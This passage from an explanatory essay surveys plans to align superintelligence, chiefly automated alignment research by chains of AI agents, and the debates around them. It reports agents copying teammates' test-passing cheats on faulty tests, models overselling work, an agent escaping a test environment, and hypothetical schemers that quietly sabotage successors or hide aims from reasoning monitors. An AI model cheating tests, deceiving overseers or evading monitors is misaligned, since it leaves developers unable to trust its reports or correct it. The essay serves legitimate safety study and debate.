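The critics whom Kim and colleagues describe go further, arguing that theorising about superintelligence is premature because nobody can design a method for a system whose abilities are unknown. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* concedes that it is hard to tell who is making progress on the theory. Still, weak methods for present models don't show that theory is useless, and some theorists have made predictions that researchers could check. In early 2023 Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training a model only to predict text would produce a predictor rather than an agent with its own goals. Hubinger considers this largely confirmed, and has cut his estimate of the chance that such training leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

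The theory also takes few people away from other work. The essay estimates that only tens of people worldwide focus on what it regards as the central questions. Garriga-Alonso reaches a similar conclusion about speculative work from the opposite premise, that present methods are good enough. So the maturity of present methods doesn't determine whether the theory is premature. That depends more on whether researchers will have time to study the harder problem once they can observe it.

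The most drastic conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and says that developers may need to slow down or stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar case to Transformer's readers. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

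The immaturity of present techniques doesn't justify a halt by itself. If poor methods produce a badly aligned chatbot, its developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The case for a halt also needs step 5, the claim that a failure may be irreversible. Garriga-Alonso rejects that step for the next generations of models because he expects people to survive many failures and learn from them. But even an optimist about alignment can accept the conclusion, since Dalrymple's lower estimate still leaves about a one in 20 chance of extinction.

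A halt would also leave the technical problem unsolved, and people would need to work on it to know when building could safely resume. Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

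## Automated alignment research: the plan to let each model align the next

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to align superintelligence indirectly. It would first align an AI system about as good at alignment research as the team's own staff, then run that system on a vast amount of computing power and have it help align more capable systems. Leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still support versions of this plan. The main difficulty is knowing whether the AI's research is correct.

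### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set the team the goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. The work on the first automated researcher had three parts. The team would look for a training method that worked on tasks people struggle to evaluate. It would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its methods detected the worst of them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence also convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

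The weak-to-strong experiment came out of this programme, but the team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20%. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company broke up a later alignment team, apparently formed in September 2024, and gave its members other roles. These events are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but they are little evidence about the plan itself, because nobody had got far enough to test it.

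### Why a chain of small steps might work

The plan is meant to avoid a large capability gap. People align a system they can still judge, use it to help judge a slightly more capable one, and repeat.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents. Agent 0 works with human researchers to develop alignment techniques for Agent 1 and to gather evidence on whether they worked. If the evidence is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the people working on Agent 2. People hand over more of the research at each stage.

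Each stage ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 of the agents given a 99% chance of being safe are in fact safe. Because Agent 1 will do research on Agent 2, the people assessing Agent 1 must also ask whether they will be able to check that research. If nobody can, the chain stops even if Agent 1 is safe.

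The chain resembles a mathematical proof by induction, in which a sound first case and a step that always works are enough to reach any number. A step that usually works is not enough. Suppose there are ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of being sound. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Multiplying the steps' reliabilities gives the chain's reliability even if the steps aren't independent, provided each step's reliability is its chance of holding once all the earlier ones have held. That chance might rise along the chain as developers learn from their successes, or fall as the systems become harder to understand.

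A chain of agents is also much safer if developers can see its failures. If they caught and repaired half of them in time, each step would be 97.5% reliable and the whole chain about 78% reliable.

### The plan in 2026

OpenAI's current chief scientist restated the plan in September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants to focus increasingly automated research on new ideas for alignment and monitoring, and to build safety cases step by step for more capable systems. This is partly because researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

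OpenAI's aim has broadened since 2023. The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, describes the aim as an automated AI researcher. Such a system could also speed up the research that makes models more capable. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

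He also reports a problem with OpenAI's main way of checking its models, which is to read their written reasoning. Models increasingly mix that reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and this supervision puts pressure on the models to make it look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out their steps. In a chain of agents, this check would weaken as the agents became more capable.

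At Anthropic, Leike still hopes to build a model that people trust more than themselves to do alignment research. According to Transformer, he thinks leading models are becoming more aligned with every iteration. According to Greenblatt, companies want to hand over safety work because they fear that people will otherwise get "left in the dust" once AI improves itself.

In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarizes the odds Christiano gave him in November 2026. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while rapidly improving one another.

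These odds apply to each approach alone. If two approaches each had a 50% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one worked. If both depended on the same assumption, the second might not improve the odds at all. Christiano's other estimate, a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, doesn't contradict this one because it covers all the methods together and an earlier stage.

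He also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports. People would then need AI to measure and review other AI, even though AI systems can obscure what they are doing.

### What automated researchers can already do

Agents already do some alignment research well. The nine agents that raised the weak-to-strong score are one example, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a broader test. Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions, and they did not know that a further benchmark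 existed.

On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the original model for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

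Chen and colleagues picked faults that they could already measure with benchmarks chosen and validated by people. This mattered because when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates such experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment means and how to measure it. He expects agents to become good at the experiments because they require much the same skills as capabilities research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Yet he thinks automating it well would come close to solving the alignment problem, because the resulting researchers could prepare everything else. The third type is direct alignment work, such as auditing a particular system's training data. He warns that optimizing for the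 best available measure of alignment in this work might produce a worse system than following one's best guess about how to train it.

### How honest assistants could produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are not scheming and the research appears to succeed, the safety assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, leading a company to confidently deploy a misaligned system. They set aside the possibilities that an agent sabotages the research, or that people and agents together fail to find a solution and know they have failed. An agent that isn't scheming in their sense can still oversell its work or cheat on a test, as current models do.

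The errors would enter through fuzzy tasks, which depend on judgement. Early in the process, agents run experiments and people judge what the results imply. But even work that looks clear-cut requires agents to make judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the result. Later, agents would propose their own measures and lines of research and write much of the safety assessment, while people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

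Scientists often misjudge evidence too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. The decisive test of a safety assessment might be deploying the system, which could cause catastrophic harm before anyone found the error.

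*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that agents could speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment. When the outcome of a task is safe to observe, a researcher can try something, see what happens and adjust, but alignment research may lack such tasks.

None of this is unique to AI, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors would be harder to catch than a person's.

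- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Further training could make them harder still to spot.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under test what the test is for, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
- Copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
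- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and an assessment that draws on thousands of studies can hide complicated links between them.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

Some evidence already supports the first reason. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The last reason is a forecast. A proof checker would help only if someone could state formally what "this model is safe" means.

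An agent's mistakes can also spread through the research that builds on them. At present, people usually invent the measures, such as the share of a performance gap recovered, and agents try to improve the scores. If agents also invent the measures, a flaw in a measure will affect all the work that optimizes for it. Transformer compares this risk to the effect of a high-profile 2006 paper on the causes of Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but scientists cited it thousands of times, and it helped guide the field for nearly 20 years. AI systems that train one another could go as far off course in months.

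### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if researchers honestly report the uncertainty in every study it includes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the characters it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

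Suppose a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing each of ten studies. If the studies are independent, it would pass all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If it passes each study exactly when one shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, it would pass all ten 10% of the time. In both cases, a reviewer who examined the studies one by one would find the same 10% risk in each.

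The difference also affects the final assessment. Suppose that before the studies there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming (odds of 1 to 4), and that a safe model always passes. By Bayes' rule, each independent pass divides the odds of scheming by ten.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
| --- | --- |
| Before any study | 20% |
| One study passed | 2.4% |
| Ten studies passed, all independent | About 1 in 40 billion |
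| Ten studies passed, all on one shared assumption | 2.4% |
| The same ten, and one study that doesn't need the assumption | 0.25% |

If ten studies share an assumption, the last nine add nothing to the first. One more study on a different basis reduces the risk about tenfold. Thousands of similar studies from an automated research programme might therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

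Real cases fall between the two extremes, but even a partial overlap leaves a substantial risk. If half of each study's 10% risk came from the shared assumption, a scheming model would still pass all ten about 5% of the time.

Some overlaps are easy to see, such as two papers examining a network with the same tool. Others come from the agents' common training or from biases that human reviewers share. A group of papers can also be linked even if no two of them are. Overlaps can appear suddenly too. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it could not do so fail at once.

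An agent could select a few key studies, which would make the links easier to follow, but people would then have to trust its selection. Safety engineers already use networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help. These networks can include only the links that somebody has thought of.

### Two remedies and their gaps

If people can't count on correcting mistakes later, agents have to do these fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Training on direct human feedback won't ensure that, because human approval is the unreliable signal that caused the problem. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

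Developers could train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over to the real one. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. To predict the results, the agent may have to learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns only to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody can directly measure how well it designs such experiments.

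Some people expect that reinforcement learning on a wider range of checkable tasks will carry over by itself to tasks that are hard to check, since models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers always had a reliable signal for it.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of these would still be fuzzy. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. The method helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

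Recombining the parts is also harder than in the debates that theorists have studied, which deal with deductive arguments. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing protocol handles that dependence satisfactorily. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could assess each study correctly, combine them as if they were independent, and report a risk of one in 40 billion when the true figure is 2.4%.

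Researchers can work on these gaps now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict sets of linked events, and having them repeat research projects that finished after their training data ends, so that only the testers know the right answer. Researchers could also have an agent plant errors in a body of papers and see which ones reviewers miss. A further proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments. A second agent would then try to use those experiments to predict the conclusions of the full body of research. If it succeeded, people would have much less to check and fewer links between results to consider.

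### Why people would still have to work on the hard parts

Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he gives four reasons why people must keep working on the hard parts themselves. Automation will arrive gradually, so the hard problems may come up while the research still needs a lot of human work. Aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of them. People who haven't studied these problems won't know what they want the automated researcher to do or be able to give it feedback. And a company in a race might not have time to do all the work at the end.

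The third reason fits the results of Chen and colleagues. Their agents needed people to define the faults and choose the tests, though not to suggest a method. That preparation is largely missing for the hard parts of alignment.

Defenders of the plan answer the second reason by arguing that an automated researcher could be useful without being fully aligned, provided that its developers make it very difficult for the system to sabotage their work. Hubinger supports this approach, called control, as a second line of defence that would work for some range of capabilities. Control does less to address the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because agents make those errors without trying to sabotage anything.

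Carlsmith (2025) offers a broader defence in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He argues that a lot of empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he thinks some other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much the plan depends on judgements that experiments can't settle, and less about individual experiments.

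Defenders also point out that a new model is less capable than its finished predecessor for most of its training. Developers could instil its values while the older model can still supervise it easily, then try to preserve those values as it improves. But Pachocki says that a model with generally aligned patterns of thought can learn, with enough training on very hard objectives, to bend those patterns towards whatever achieves the goal. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

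Others, including Leike and Garriga-Alonso, rely on correcting failures as they appear. According to Transformer, Dalrymple is optimistic about having weaker but aligned models monitor stronger ones, particularly because current models are more aligned than he had expected. If failures are usually visible, correcting them resolves much of the worry about ten steps at 95%. It doesn't help in the case of the ten studies, where people see a good result and no failure to correct.

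Finally, defenders can point out that the alternative is to rely on human researchers alone, who also make errors of judgement and may not keep up if AI development continues at its present speed. That is a good argument for using agents in alignment research, but it doesn't show that the resulting assessments would be reliable enough to justify building the next system.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

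A company might hope to catch errors by having many agents share their work and check one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how agents respond to a teammate that cheats. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

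The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments with somewhat different conditions.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
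| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but a third of the agents who then saw the cheat broke the rule anyway. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Agents were more likely to copy a cheat if the system had accepted it, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A warning worked much better when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. Only 20% of agents cheated in that case.

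Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

This gives agents another way to make the same mistake, besides their common training. If ten agents each cheated 4% of the time independently, all ten would almost never cheat together. If each cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, all ten would cheat together in about 54% of cases. Treating their ten results as separate evidence would then be badly misleading.

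For a chain of agents, it matters whether the habit passes from one piece of work to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Handing over notes instead of a whole conversation may therefore be an easy precaution, though Vaid did not test what happens if a cheat enters the data that trains a later model.

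The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Copying is also not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

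Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the system accepts the work. Programmers can write such tests because they know what correct code should do, but for much of alignment research, nobody yet knows what the tests would be.

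## The dispute over skipping the intermediate stage

A chain of models that help align one another needs intermediate systems and enough time to study them. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded a company that planned to release nothing before superintelligence. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, but critics say their argument leaves out the intermediate stage. Both disputes are about how much people can learn from systems that can't yet overpower them.

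### Safe Superintelligence's direct route

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI's founding statement describes the company as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with superintelligence as its only product. According to the statement, product cycles would not distract its staff, and its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI faced such pressure when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, partly because users liked it. SSI planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but the statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure that.

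Some observers suspected that SSI would become one more competitor, like earlier companies whose founders had promised to be safer. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever in November 2025, raised a more basic objection. He could think of no other field of engineering where people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

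Sutskever answered that even the direct route would include a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. Asked whether the direct route was still the plan, he said "maybe". That route would spare the company the trade-offs of market competition. But he now put more weight on releasing AI early and in stages, because most people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine systems very different from those they use every day. He also described the superintelligence he envisioned as a very fast learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old, that would pick up professions on the job by trial and error.

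This brings his plan closer to those of his competitors, but if SSI's first release were already such a learner, the public would first experience its failures when it was already very capable. A system that keeps learning after release may also come to differ from the one its developers tested.

SSI has since grown but shown little of its work. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia invested in it and agreed to supply enough computing power to increase its capacity tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports Sutskever as saying SSI had research worth scaling up, and The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports him as saying the research concerned overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. In August an SSI investor said the company's first language model was days away.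 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports speculation that this model can change its own weights as it reads, but Sutskever had said nothing about it.

Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that in October the company's website still named a safe superintelligence as its only product. An ordinary language model would be an intermediate product, so releasing one would mean giving up the direct route in its original form.

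### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the alignment of superintelligence since long before chatbots. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and MIRI's essay *The Problem* both argue that researchers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to overpower people, but that somebody will eventually apply those methods to a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, people won't be able to correct them and try again, so the methods have to work the first time.

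This adds a claim about evidence to step 5 of the argument. A system with hidden aims has a reason to behave well while people can stop it, but loses that reason once they can't. Its good behaviour in earlier tests, however many it passes, is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

Slow progress doesn't remove the problem, because there will still be a first system that could win a conflict with humanity. But slow progress can make that system more like the one before it and give people longer to prepare. The main dispute is over how much these two things help.

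Yudkowsky and Soares would have researchers study the weaker AI systems that already exist while companies stop building new ones. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that nobody knows exactly why Sydney, the 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened its users. They think existing models could occupy researchers for decades, and they reject the claim that companies must keep building stronger models to learn how to align them. They also regard the whole current approach to AI as a dead end for alignment.

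### MacAskill's objection

William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on the long-term future, objected in his review of the book that this account skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use "potentially vast quantities of AI labour" to help align the next generation of models. He expects such a period because he thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence are unlikely. There would still be a first critical try, but it would come after much more research than people could do alone.

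*Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (2025) responds that this plan needs more than slow progress. AI systems must also become good at alignment research before they become dangerous. People must be able to give them clear objectives and verify the results. This kind of work must be able to solve the problem. Others must not build a dangerous system in the meantime, or use the same AI labour to speed up capabilities.

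If each of these five conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held. But the conditions are linked, since slower progress would also leave more time to find ways of verifying results. Listing enough conditions makes almost any plan look unlikely, and the argument that the first critical try will fail also depends on conditions.

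The post also compares alignment to an excavation where workers may dig through sand and then hit bedrock, meaning questions that no amount of human-level labour could answer. This argument became less persuasive in 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians. Those problems were precisely stated, though, and the post's complaint that nobody has specified what the automated researchers should do still applies to much of alignment.

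One commenter thought these arguments missed the best version of the plan, in which a company has a lead over its rivals and sincerely tries to use it for alignment. The commenter's own objection was that people would have to spend so much time telling good research from research that only looks good that the plan would probably speed up progress no more than threefold. A simple formula shows why checking could have this effect. If checking that only people can do makes up a share h of the work, and AI does the rest k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

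1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose checking takes a third of research time and AI does everything else 100 times as fast. Research then goes about 2.9 times as fast. If AI's mistakes are so well hidden that checking takes twice as long, the speedup falls to about 1.5 times. If better tools halve the checking time, it rises to about 5.8 times. Another commenter on the post was hopeful about such tools, such as probes that flag likely errors. In this example, faster checking would speed up alignment research far more than faster agents would, since even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speedup above 3 times unless checking also became faster.

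### Learning from failures that people survive

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety work because he expects current strategies to be enough, rejects the idea of a single critical try. Developers learned something about what to avoid when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, just as engineers build the next bridge differently after one falls. He expects developers to keep learning from failures because he doesn't think a new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Training a model takes enormous capital, a model improves relatively slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth.

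Hubinger, whose team tests Anthropic's alignment methods, agrees that no single new model is likely to take over the world directly. He worries instead about a misaligned model that helps design its successor. If it could align the successor with its own aims, it could leave any takeover to a later, stronger model. Its sabotage of the design work might be as small as reversing the sign of an experimental result, which would take so little reasoning that it might not show up in the model's written reasoning.

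People would survive such a failure when it happened, but they would learn from it only if they noticed it. The bridge comparison works because a fallen bridge is hard to miss. Garriga-Alonso replies that developers would have plenty of time to examine the suspect model, with help from its predecessor and from probes of its activations. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers would detect the failure, which researchers can test by planting sabotage in a research project and seeing whether reviewers find it.

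### How large each jump is

Small jumps would help because each system would be easier for its predecessor to supervise. Kim and colleagues base their case for superalignment partly on this idea. They assume that if a model knows more than people but does not yet perform as well as they do, developers can close a moderate gap between its potential and actual performance without perfect training answers. They propose alternating between improving a model's competence and its conformity to human values, so that neither gets far ahead. They present this as a condition for success that they think current methods don't meet.

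The evidence for the premise is mixed. In the weak-to-strong experiments, intermediate models helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling. The jumps between models would also have to stay small, and Hubinger doubts that they will. He argues that capabilities are growing exponentially, so each jump will be larger than the one before. The length of the tasks a model can complete has grown exponentially, which supports him. Critics answer that the logarithm of the same measure rises in a straight line, as ratings based on users' preferences roughly did up to late 2025. If models go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks and then to four-hour tasks, the second jump is twice as large in hours, but both jumps double the task length.

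A unit of capability is useful for oversight if it predicts whether the weaker system will catch the stronger one. The choice of unit matters a great deal, as the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used for oversight games shows. The table assumes that each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at these games.

| Gap between a model and the next | Chance of successful oversight if the overseer has no advantage | Chance if the overseer has a 400-point advantage |
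| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 points | 36% | 85% |
| 200 points | 24% | 76% |
| 400 points | 9% | 50% |
| 800 points | 1% | 9% |

If every new model is 100 points ahead of the last, the chance stays at the figure in the top row. If the gap doubles each time, the chance moves down one row with each generation, and by the fourth generation oversight nearly always fails, even for an overseer with a large advantage.

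Smooth progress on a general measure can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late November 2026, Pachocki describes the abilities that appeared as the company's models got better at predicting text. He measures prediction by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that came next, so lower values are better. The middle column of the table converts log-perplexity to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

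| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece | What OpenAI saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The mathematical results came soon after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A step that looks small could therefore give a system an ability that nobody had prepared for.

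The steps have also been uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. The models became much more capable during those three years, but the gains came from later stages of training.

### How long the stage lasts

The 2025 reply to MacAskill points out that even the slow transition he describes would take only months to years. Since then, direct evidence has emerged that progress is speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably came from AI helping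 with the research. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic had removed on the grounds that it could help others speed up too.

Four years' worth of progress takes two years at twice the earlier speed. If the speed doubled again after the first year, the same progress would take only 18 months. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded by making 2027 his baseline for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and that Christiano now sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks people changed their forecasts too much, and that things could still look mostly normal in 2029.

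A shorter stage would not necessarily contain less alignment research. If AI doubled the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, each new model would get as much safety work as before, in half the time. If it doubled the speed of capabilities research but made alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, each model would get 25% less. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI speeds up most easily, so it doesn't show that alignment research has accelerated equally. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match the acceleration possible in pretraining.

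If the pace doubles, human reviewers have half as many hours for each new model unless a company hires more of them or slows down. This affects MacAskill's objection more than Garriga-Alonso's optimism about small jumps, because the jumps would still be small if they came faster. But there would be less time to notice a failure and act on it before the next model arrived.

### Whether early problems resemble later ones

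Hubinger compared the easier version of alignment to inventing the steam engine. One reply is that people could fail even at this easier version. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump for drawing water in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes. Decades of experience with pumps had given nobody a reason to think about brakes, because a pump stays in one place.

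In the same way, developers might learn how their latest model hides its aims, fix the problem and move on to a much more capable one. The new model might then pass the checks that caught its predecessor. Even if its fault were easy to fix, developers could not fix it if the system had already escaped their control.

The steam engine comparison assumes that a crash would be fatal, while Garriga-Alonso's comparison with bridges assumes that people survive and rebuild. Neither can show which assumption is right for AI, but the steam engine shows that a method can work well on every machine so far and still omit something that only the next machine will need.

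Garriga-Alonso gives a reason to expect less of this with language models. They learn to behave from human writing, which contains many examples of bad people but no real record of a misaligned superintelligence. He therefore expects their misbehaviour to stay recognisably human, even if its consequences become more serious. Hubinger expects training that rewards the pursuit of power to change this. He suspects that misbehaviour has been so blatant only because today's models are not capable enough to show the harder kind.

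The case of the OpenAI models that misused an internal software system for two months gives both sides some support. A 2023 chatbot could not have failed in this way, so a new ability brought a new kind of problem. The company survived the failure and learned from it, but only because a crash exposed it.

### Agreed limits on capability

The length of the intermediate stage also depends on what companies decide. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their two principles: there should be limits on superintelligence relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and passing each limit should require proof of sufficient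 safeguards.

Altman and Brockman think limits would be necessary even if alignment succeeded, because humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Sutskever had similarly suggested in his interview a year earlier that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he did not know how to do it.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment. The company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor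 to today's monitors of written reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies test on different texts, a given score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without improving the score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of the error it could ever remove if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30. The same change in score could be a large jump or a small one, and a limit would need to distinguish the two.

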